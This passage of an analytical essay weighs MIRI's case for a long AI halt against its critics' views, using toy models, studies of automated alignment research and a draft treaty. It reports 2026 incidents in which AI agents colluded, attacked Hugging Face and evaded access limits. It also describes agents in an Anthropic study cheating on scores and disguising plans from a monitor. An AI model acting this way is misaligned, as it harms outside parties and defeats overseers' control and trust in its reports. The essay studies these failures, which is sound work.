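The agent has the same values in every row, and its strength can increase as gradually as we like. When it is weak, it does about as badly as chance, so an observer might well mistake it for a beginner that will improve with practice. When it is strong, it causes the collision almost every time. Yudkowsky expects some faults to appear only at high levels of ability, and this agent is a simple example because its fault looks like incompetence until then.

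The theorem shows that such an agent can exist, but not how often training would produce one. If training gets one of the four railway values wrong, at random, and replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1, the agent will rate the collision highest only one time in 40. The risk grows as the world becomes more complicated. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so an agent that misjudges ten of them is wrong about less than 1 percent of the settings. If those ten values are random, it has about a 65 percent chance of rating at least one of them above 0.9. It would then pursue a setting it had picked more or less by accident, which might or might not be harmless.

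The model also leaves out nearly everything the critics rely on. Its researchers check the agent once, release it and never correct it, whereas real developers could watch a weak version cause collisions and find the wrong value. They could also build agents that optimise less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend work on such designs, including the quantilizer, which picks at random from some top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. This ought to be safer, though Yudkowsky would say that such an agent could not do anything decisive. In a second version of the model, where the world has infinitely many states, catastrophic agents can pass no matter how strict the check is.

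### The failures of 2026

In July 2026 people had to deal with a serious AI failure that nobody had staged. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them.

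The world survived this failure easily, though Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion. People also noticed it, but the developer identified its own agents as the likely source only a week after the attack ended, when Hugging Face had already made the attack public. This is still much better than the book's story, in which intelligence agencies keep blaming Sable's attacks on human hackers. Kraus had called that part of the story unrealistic, and on this evidence he was right.

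The diagnosis took longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. In 2024 Barnett doubted that models of about this generation would spontaneously want resources or their own survival, and METR's account is consistent with his view. But an interest in their own test was enough to lead the agents to attack an outside company.

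OpenAI then announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the part of its training that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A similar incident followed about three weeks after that run began. According to the Press Trust of India's report on OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different set of incidents, in which agents had probed United States government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

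The September failure was less harmful than the July one, and OpenAI caught it much sooner. The two may have had different causes, since the September failure involved one agent evading a restriction during training, while the July failure involved hundreds cooperating in an attack. In both cases, though, agents got past barriers meant to contain them. If the same weakness caused both failures, the August corrections had not removed it, which would fit Yudkowsky's prediction that problems may return after a first patch. But ten weeks is very little time to fix a difficult problem. A fair comparison would need to look at the same company's agents after a year or two of work, which isn't possible yet.

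The most encouraging episode for the critics came on 28 September, when Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the report, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault itself, before the public had access to the model, and held back, at least for a time, despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Christiano feared that institutions would not take this step. But the tests also showed that OpenAI, though able to detect the fault, had not yet learned how to train it away, since it was still present in a newer model after a summer in which the company had good reason to look for it.

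All of these failures were therefore retries for systems of that strength. They also came quickly, since Yudkowsky's imagined civilisation gets one attempt every four years, while OpenAI went through at least two rounds of failure, investigation and attempted repair in a single summer. MIRI and its critics disagree about how useful each round is, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Investigators learned a lot about how agents behave together when nobody is watching closely, and much of this probably applies to more capable agents. But they did not find a lasting correction, even for systems of roughly the same strength.

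The agents had also left behind tens of thousands of messages and files, which METR's investigators could use to reconstruct what the agents had done and why. A more capable system that expected an investigation and had something to hide would have reason to leave much less evidence.

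## Whether AI labour could shorten the decades

Pope, Christiano and Barnett answer MIRI by arguing that developers already get harmless attempts. Other researchers focus on the 50 or 100 years in MIRI's concession. Yudkowsky had human scientists in mind when he gave those figures. AI systems can work day and night in thousands of copies, so if alignment needs 50 years of human research, they might do that work in a few. This proposal, called automated alignment research, depends on whether AI can do the right kind of work and whether people can tell that it has.

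### From superalignment to "AI for AI safety"

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that humans could aim for a minimum viable product rather than solve the whole problem themselves. This would be an AI just good enough at alignment research to take over much of the work. In July 2023 OpenAI adopted this as its plan. Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever announced a "superalignment" team with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic, where he continued this work.

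Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* defends the idea at length. He treats it as the most important part of what he calls "AI for AI safety", which means using AI labour to improve people's ability to handle the alignment problem. He argues that AIs may soon speed up the development of more powerful AIs, and that safety work would probably run out of time if it still relied on slow and scarce human labour.

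For Carlsmith, the minimum viable product is AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that building this cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if humans could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the helper and then use it for the rest of the work. They might be able to build the helper even if they could never build the superintelligence alone. Carlsmith used to ask how hard alignment would be for humans working alone, and now thinks this was the wrong question.

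Yudkowsky seems to grant Carlsmith's starting point, since he says humans could solve alignment without AI help. But he means humans with unlimited retries, who would learn from each disaster that their latest solution was wrong. An AI researcher can propose solutions faster, but people would need another way to find out which ones are wrong.

### How much time a speed-up would save

Suppose alignment would take *T* years of human work, a share *s* of that work cannot be sped up, and AI does the rest *a* times faster. The whole job then takes *T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*a*) years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps less than people hope.

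For illustration, if *T* is 50 years, *s* is 20 percent and *a* is 20, the slow part takes 10 years and the rest takes 2, for a total of 12. An infinitely fast AI would save only 2 more years.

| Share of the work that cannot be hurried | AI does the rest 5 times faster | 20 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 30 years | 26 years | 25 years |
| 20 percent | 18 years | 12 years | 10 years |
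| 5 percent | 12 years | 5 years | 3 years |

The share of the work that AI can't speed up matters more than the speed of the AI. Even if AI did everything else instantly, that share would have to be under 8 percent to fit 50 years of work into the four years OpenAI gave its team, and under 4 percent to fit it into the two years or so that Yudkowsky expects the leading developer to have before others catch up. Nobody has measured this share. It would include experiments that take a fixed time to run and judgements that people must make themselves.

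The formula's 50 years also come from Yudkowsky's imagined world, where researchers can repeat a lethal experiment. AI labour shortens the time between attempts on a dangerous system but doesn't make a failed attempt survivable. In the table of retries and time, this would be the case with ample time but no retries, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is not enough. AIs could run many more harmless experiments on weaker systems, but the value of those experiments depends on whether the results transfer to dangerous systems, as it does when humans run them.

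AI would speed up dangerous work too. If a lethal AI is 10 years of human work away, and only 5 percent of that work cannot be hurried, a 20-fold speed-up of the rest brings it within a year, while alignment still takes 12 years. In this example, AI labour cuts the time people would have to hold back the dangerous system from 40 years to 11, but they would have to start within a year instead of in 10. Carlsmith accepts something like this, and says that restraint in building more capable AI remains extremely important even if the automation works.

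In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares writes that AIs will be able to help with capabilities long before they can help with alignment. He agrees that alignment will be much easier once people have a real AGI to work with, but thinks destroying the world will be much easier then too. One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gave a reason why AI might help with capabilities first. Developers can measure progress in capabilities by revenue or, later, by the world's output of chips and electricity, and can recover from a failure and try again. For alignment they have only human judgement, which may be faulty.

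### What AI researchers could do in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to correct ten known faults in language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and stating something the model has reason to know is false. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw the score and tried again.

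Each fault had three to five public benchmarks, and the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one and neglecting the others. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

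Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also helped on tests the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those they had practised on. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals for almost every fault.

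Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six human researchers closed 20 percent. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

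The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores. The geometric mean also heavily penalises a single attempt, since a method that fixed two benchmarks but missed a third scored zero. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of retries than for the superiority of AI researchers. Fairer evidence of the agents' independence is that 30 runs starting from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own ideas.

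Another test came closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, a weaker AI aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is an impressive result for two and a half days of work, but the two models were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on a general index of ability), and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks.

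People had already identified all ten faults and learned to measure them. Anthropic's research blog calls the report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's own title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to work towards if a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also expect slower progress on faults that appear only when an AI works for days, because each experiment would also take days. In the formula, harder faults have a larger slow share.

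A monitoring program, followed by a closer review of the suspicious cases, found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. Others imitated the format of the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing program. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one could manipulate the tests themselves.

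In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study with a similar design, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is a small-scale version of humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. The agents again outperformed human researchers. In both studies, a computer could score every attempt.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research without an automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other was about ways to detect that a model's data has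 changed since its training. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running costs, and further money for chips. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had begun with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tested a few signals inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one grader called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their running budget unspent.

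The agents could get criticism from AI reviewers as they worked, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws that the humans later found, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents added caveats without rethinking the research. When a more lenient outside reviewer approved an early draft, both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who knew that an AI had written the work might have marked it down. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. For now, their result suggests that the agents lacked judgement about which evidence would answer a question, and that the part of alignment research that depends on this judgement would still go at human speed.

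A later study, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), helps reconcile these results. Agents and humans created benchmarks, and humans still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas. Anthropic's agents did not need human ideas, but humans had already chosen and checked the benchmarks that measured those agents' success. The study also found that current agents are poor at locating the cheating in a piece of research, which is a problem for any plan in which AIs check one another's work.

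### Yudkowsky on asking AI for help

Shortly after the Bankless interview, its hosts held a second session and asked Yudkowsky whether people could ask a nearly superintelligent AI how to solve alignment. He answered that a superintelligence could tell them if it wanted to answer honestly, but that people would need to have solved alignment already to make it want to. He added that solving alignment is one of the hardest jobs to align an AI to do, because it requires understanding AI design, human psychology, and how enemies might attack a system, all of which would also help the AI deceive or defeat people. He would rather ask an AI to work on nanotechnology, where the physics is easier to check.

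This reply is strong against a plan that relies on an AI's honesty, but the agents of 2026 were useful without being trustworthy. Some of them cheated, but researchers could still trust the results because they could test each method themselves. The agents were also too weak to take over the world. So for at least some period, AIs can do useful alignment work without being lethal, though the Anthropic studies show this only for work that a computer can score.

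In a spring 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Yudkowsky on this point, observing that in most fields people find it easier to check an answer than to come up with one. Yudkowsky thought alignment was an exception. If an AI predicts how a protein folds, researchers can check the prediction by crystallography. If it proposes a method for aligning a superintelligence, they can test the method's predictions only while the system is too weak to kill them. The method could pass every such test and still fail once the system is strong enough for its alignment to matter, in which case everyone would die.

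Yudkowsky added that people who follow the subject had spent ten years unable to decide whether he or Christiano was right, even though both were honest humans, and that they would do no better with two aliens that might be lying. Patel replied that two concrete proposals would be easier to compare than two general outlooks. He has a point, since much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about forecasts. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that looking at a proposal would not show what the system would do once it became dangerously smart.

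Patel then suggested asking the AI for a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky answered that anyone able to state the right theorem would already have done 99.99 percent of the work. If the AI chose the theorem, people would have to trust its explanation of what the theorem meant. He also thought that training the AI on human approval would not help, because it would learn which mistakes people overlook, and he expected it could fool him too.

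### Telling real solutions from false ones

Another of Soares's three obstacles, which concerns him more than lying AIs, is that without a mature science of AI, no bureaucracy could reliably tell real solutions from fake ones. He imagines that the world has stopped the race and that officials must now decide who may build something more powerful. One company reports that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI cannot yet deceive people, and a third says it will direct a large bureaucracy of AIs to solve alignment. Soares thinks officials could not choose well among such claims, and that there might be no company giving the right answer, which is that nobody understands these systems well enough to go on. The companies would have money and status, and a regulator who could not explain what was missing would find it hard to keep refusing them.

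Even specialists struggle to judge ordinary research. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. The graders in the Kirgis study were much surer, but they had spent months on the question they were judging, and the AI agents' papers were plainly bad. When an AI proposes a way to align a superintelligence, nobody will have already solved the problem, and the proposal may look excellent.

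Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, make a related argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* without assuming that the AI is dishonest. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents judges whether the next is safe. They separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, where they often cannot. Human judgement is consistently wrong on some fuzzy tasks, and an AI that learned from human approval would inherit the errors. Its mistakes would also be the ones its reviewers were least likely to catch, because training would have removed those they could catch more easily.

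A safety assessment must also combine many results, and they may all be wrong for the same reason. If five independent tests each have a 1 in 5 chance of missing a scheming AI, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000, but it rises to 1 in 5 if the tests share a single blind spot. Research by many copies of one AI is more likely to share a blind spot than research by separate human teams. Bowkis and colleagues note that human scientists make such mistakes too. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks a safe way to correct such errors, since people might discover them only after releasing the AI.

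### Which results people can check

Whether verification is easier than discovery therefore depends on the result.

| Result | How people could check it | What the check would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A way to make an AI misbehave | Try it and see | Whether a stronger AI would have the same fault |
| A training method that reduces a known fault | Score it on tests the researcher has not seen | Faults that nobody has measured |
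| A formal proof | Run proof-checking software | Whether the theorem means that the AI is safe |
| An explanation of how part of a network works | Alter that part and see whether the explanation predicts the effect | How much of the network it explains |
| A judgement that the next AI is not scheming | Have experts weigh indirect evidence | Whether the evidence shares a blind spot |
| A claim that a method will work on an AI able to take over | No safe test exists | Whether the claim is true |

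People can usually check the first four kinds of result with less effort than it takes to find them. Yudkowsky agrees about explanations of networks. He told Patel that people can see whether a result in this work is good, and proposed prizes of $10 billion, and then $100 billion, to attract physicists to it. People can also confirm a failure much more easily than they can confirm safety, so AI researchers could be especially useful for breaking proposed methods. A developer would have to rely on the results in the last two rows before running a dangerous system, and researchers with Yudkowsky's retries would have settled both by experiment.

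Carlsmith is optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it, but he hopes the easier kinds of research will help with it. AI could run a huge number of experiments on how to check AIs and their work, such as testing ways to detect scheming or to supervise AIs that know more than their supervisors. Carlsmith lists many ways this could fail, including AIs that sabotage the research and companies that do not spend enough on it, but he still thinks it has a real chance.

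Soares says officials would face a difficult but perhaps solvable task if the science were mature enough that several teams could hand-write small programs that do what a trained network does, and could predict a system's strange failures before anyone observed them. People can check both achievements with fairly little effort, so in principle AI labour could help to produce the science he says is missing. The 2026 studies do not test his standard, because Anthropic's agents were working to improve a score, and a model's score for deception can improve without anyone learning why it deceives.

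## What a halt lasting decades would buy

If alignment needs decades and repeated attempts, and the developers of superhuman AI will have neither, the simplest conclusion is that nobody should build it yet. MIRI draws this conclusion and campaigns for an enforced international halt. A halt could provide the decades but not the retries, because nobody can learn from a superintelligence's failures without running one. The value of a halt therefore depends on what researchers could achieve in that time without retries.

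### From the concession to a halt

Yudkowsky made the argument in TIME magazine in March 2023, after an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he replied that six months was too short. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first notion of AI to the systems of 2023, he wrote, and making a superhuman AI safe, in the sense of "not killing literally everyone", could very reasonably take at least half as long. In his TED talk that April, he again said six months was not enough and asked for an international ban on large training runs. Governments would track every GPU sale and be willing to risk war to destroy an unmonitored data centre.

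Yudkowsky's TIME estimate of 30 years, half of 60, is less than the 50 or 100 years in the concession, even though the TIME estimate does not assume retries and the work ought to take longer without them. The two estimates are compatible only because he gave 30 years as a minimum, so the TIME figure is best read as the shortest halt he thought worth planning for.

In the *Full Transcript* of his earlier Bankless appearance, the hosts imagined him as God for ten years, with every AI researcher gathered on an island. He answered that a decade was "really not a lot of time", and that the researchers would have to spend most of it inventing a new kind of AI, because he could see nothing clever to do with present neural networks that people could know to be safe before trying it. He would judge their ideas himself, through some filtering system, since he trusted scientific bureaucrats even less.

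In the same interview he said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, but a month later he was asking for one. The day after the TIME article appeared, he explained to Patel that he had assumed a halt had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. He had not become more hopeful about alignment.

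### MIRI's draft agreement

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and would work for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Four members of its Technical Governance Team later drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence for "potentially decades", with no fixed term. They write that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that could last a long time and that leaders could end early.

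MIRI suggests several conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves, and should agree on which methods work for superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. A single, globally monitored project would then proceed cautiously.

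The draft limits the amount of computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a chip performs.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

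These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, so the ban would start at less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. People could still use existing models. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility.

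The draft would also have states ban or supervise research on methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways of spreading a training run across many places. Researchers could continue with anything outside these areas, including AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, factory automation and self-driving cars. They could also study how current models work and why they misbehave.

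This creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky's island plan, which depended on inventing a new kind of AI. Scher and colleagues count new kinds of AI among the dangers, because they might need far less computation and so go undetected by a system that monitors chips, and this could be true even of a design that is easier to align. Work on new designs could fall under the draft's category of controlled research, which the coalition's technical staff would review. But the reviewers would then have to tell real solutions from false ones without a mature science to guide them, which is the problem that worries Soares.

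### Thirty years without a retry

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people with three hundred years and no full-scale trials would very likely settle on a wrong answer. This seems to undermine the plan, because a thirty-year halt then does not look long enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a first attempt today has a 99 percent chance of failing, that "very likely" means 80 percent after three centuries, and that research lowers the chance at a steady rate. Thirty years would then lower it to about 97 percent.

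MIRI can reply that a halt is worthwhile even if research achieves nothing, since it keeps people alive in the meantime. The draft's stated purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction, and its conditions have no deadline, so the halt would continue if alignment never looked solved. On this view, the remark about three hundred years is an argument for a longer halt.

The protection lasts only as long as the agreement does. If an agreement has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 55 percent chance of surviving 30 years and a 13 percent chance of surviving 100. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI models parts of its draft, has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence built outside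 the agreement as comparable to a large nuclear war, so a similar record would be unacceptable to them.

MIRI also expects research during the halt to improve the odds of the eventual first attempt. Researchers could test theories on weak systems and abandon bad approaches without worrying about a rival two years behind them. Many of MIRI's critics would agree that this helps. But one proposed condition for ending the halt is that experts agree on the methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares use their story about astronomy to show that experts can agree on a false theory for centuries. Another condition is a record of success, which would come from systems too weak to be lethal. Governments could therefore meet every condition in good faith and still launch a badly aligned AI. A halt is most valuable as preparation if MIRI's critics are right that lessons from weaker systems transfer.

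### Smarter people

When Patel asked whether alignment would be solved if the world waited a few years, Yudkowsky said it would not, and that he would hope instead for ways to make people more intelligent. He thought a saner planet would shut down AI development and work on that. He would leave an exception in the law for AI trained only on biology, not on text from the internet, so that it could help with the work.

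He called the methods he listed "Hail Mary passes", meaning desperate long shots. People might learn to rationalise less by watching their own brain activity in a scanner. Scientists might scan a brain, run it as software and improve the copy. They might also alter human genes, though he doubted there would be time. He thought these projects dangerous but much less lethal than AI, because they start from minds very similar to our own, many of which are already kind. But he warned that selecting for one trait changes others too, and that trying to make someone nicer than any human has ever been could have strange results.

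Genetic enhancement is the method that most needs a long halt. A child born in 2027 with improved genes would be 25 in 2052, so a halt that began in 2026 and lasted 30 years would leave the first such researchers about four years to work. Geneticists would also need much better methods. A 2019 estimate was that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by only two or three points on average.

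Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to doubt that intelligence can replace retries. He knew Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who helped write the overconfident Dartmouth proposal of 1955, and he told Bankless that they were not idiots. They went wrong, he said, because it is hard to see what is coming before experimental evidence arrives. Cleverer people might make the same mistake for the same reason. However, his idea about brain scanners suggests that he also blames self-deception, and people who deceived themselves less might see sooner why their favourite theory was wrong. Kepler's work on Mars shows that an exceptional scientist can sometimes get further than others with the evidence available.

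Enhancement would therefore improve the odds by an unknown amount. It is also mainly Yudkowsky's hope. MIRI describes the halt as time to strengthen global coordination, make infrastructure more resilient and research how to design superhuman minds safely.

### When it would end and what it would cost

Critics object that a halt without an end date could last forever. The Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 open letter with over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, also sets no end date. It calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Neither proposal specifies how much agreement is enough.

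In MIRI's version, the United States and China would at first both have to agree to any fundamental change, so either could block the end of the halt. Either could also leave with 12 months' notice, though the other parties could use that year to remove its means of building a superintelligence. The parties would hold a review conference every three years. The halt might end when one of the two governments lost patience, whatever researchers had found out. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between keeping a halt that a secret project was evading and building a superintelligence themselves.

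If a safe superintelligence would cure diseases, waiting for it would also mean more deaths. One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought that nearly everyone would consider Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk of extinction were around 1 percent. Another replied that 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million, which would justify several decades of safety research. But about 60 million people die every year, mostly of age and illness. Someone who expected a safe superintelligence to prevent all those deaths would expect a 16-month delay to result in 80 million deaths.

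On the same assumption, a halt that removed a 10 percent risk of extinction would be worth a wait of about 13 years, and one that removed a 50 percent risk would be worth about 67. These figures count only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations, or who doubts that AI would quickly abolish death, should accept a much longer delay. Scher and colleagues add that people would keep the benefits of current AI and of specialised systems, including medical ones.

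The draft also has political drawbacks. Governments would monitor training runs and track researchers, and could attack a facility developing superintelligence if other measures failed. Scher and colleagues admit that rulers could abuse some of these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a strong argument against letting the race continue, but a weaker one against ordinary regulation.

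### Better algorithms and hidden computers

A limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest an owner could keep unmonitored, would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, which would make cheating slow. After two and a half years of progress at that rate, a single H100 could do the work of those 16. After ten years, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of about 59,000, and governments would have to inspect ordinary home computers.

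Capping the size of training runs would not by itself delay a dangerous system by decades. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If a dangerous system were five years away at that pace, and governments froze the computation but not the research, better algorithms alone would make it possible in about twelve years.

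This is why the draft restricts research, though Scher and colleagues say that doing so is normally a bad idea. The ban would have to work very well. If hidden or accidental progress still cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 each year, after 29 years one chip would do the work that once took 16. A single discovery could also undermine the ban at once, since the transformer is thought to have produced roughly two years of progress in one step.

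Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people, pay them to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists, and protect whistleblowers. Yudkowsky suggested a cruder version on Bankless, saying that with a billion dollars he might bribe researchers to leave the field and move to the equivalent of an island.

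The plan also depends on starting early. If developers had already trained an AI that could do much of AI research, governments would need to control its use as well as the training of new AIs. The draft mainly covers training. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that employees of the leading companies believed in July 2026 that they were close to automating AI research. If they are right, the draft may already need more intrusive inspections than it describes.

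### Lessons from stronger systems

A halt would also stop people from learning about AI by building it. Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development*, a summary of opposing opinions, includes the view that a pause makes the world more dangerous because people need hands-on experience to develop defences against misuse. Christiano and Pope could similarly argue that if each generation of AI shows what is wrong with current methods, alignment researchers who have only today's models will eventually stop learning anything new.

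Researchers would have years of work to do on the models that exist when a halt begins. They could keep probing these models, retraining them within limits and trying to understand their inner workings. But a halt would be most valuable early on, because researchers would probably learn less in the twentieth year than in the second.

Ending the halt could then cause the large leap in ability that critics hope to avoid. A company with decades of unused ideas to try might build a system far more capable than any studied before. The research ban reduces this danger by keeping the stock of unused ideas small. The draft would also let the coalition's technical staff test new models securely and update the training limits, so governments could raise the limits in small steps. MIRI's founders would still deny that small steps make the final one safe, since people cannot safely observe an AI that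 is able to kill them.

### The shorter delays sought in 2026

AI companies began to talk about slowing down in 2026, though only temporarily. In June, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

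On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among those who signed, according to Fortune (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that companies, governments and society "may need the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and notes that it concerns mechanisms for the future and does not ask anyone to slow down now.

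Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, according to The Decoder. It does not specify how long a slowdown should last, but without a worldwide agreement a slowdown would probably have to be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

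How much a delay of a year or two would improve safety depends on how fast research reduces the danger. The table below continues the illustration based on MIRI's remark about three hundred years and compares it with a more hopeful one. One reader of Amodei's writing put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20 percent if the leading company had only a three-month lead, and substantially lower if it had two or three years and used them well. The hopeful case starts from that 20 percent and assumes, arbitrarily, that each year of delay removes 30 percent of the remaining risk.

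| Length of delay | Chance of disaster, illustration of MIRI's view | Chance of disaster, illustration of a critic's view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 percent | 20 percent |
| 2 years | 98.9 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 years | 98.6 percent | 3 percent |
| 30 years | 97 percent | Below 0.01 percent |
| 300 years | 80 percent | Practically none |

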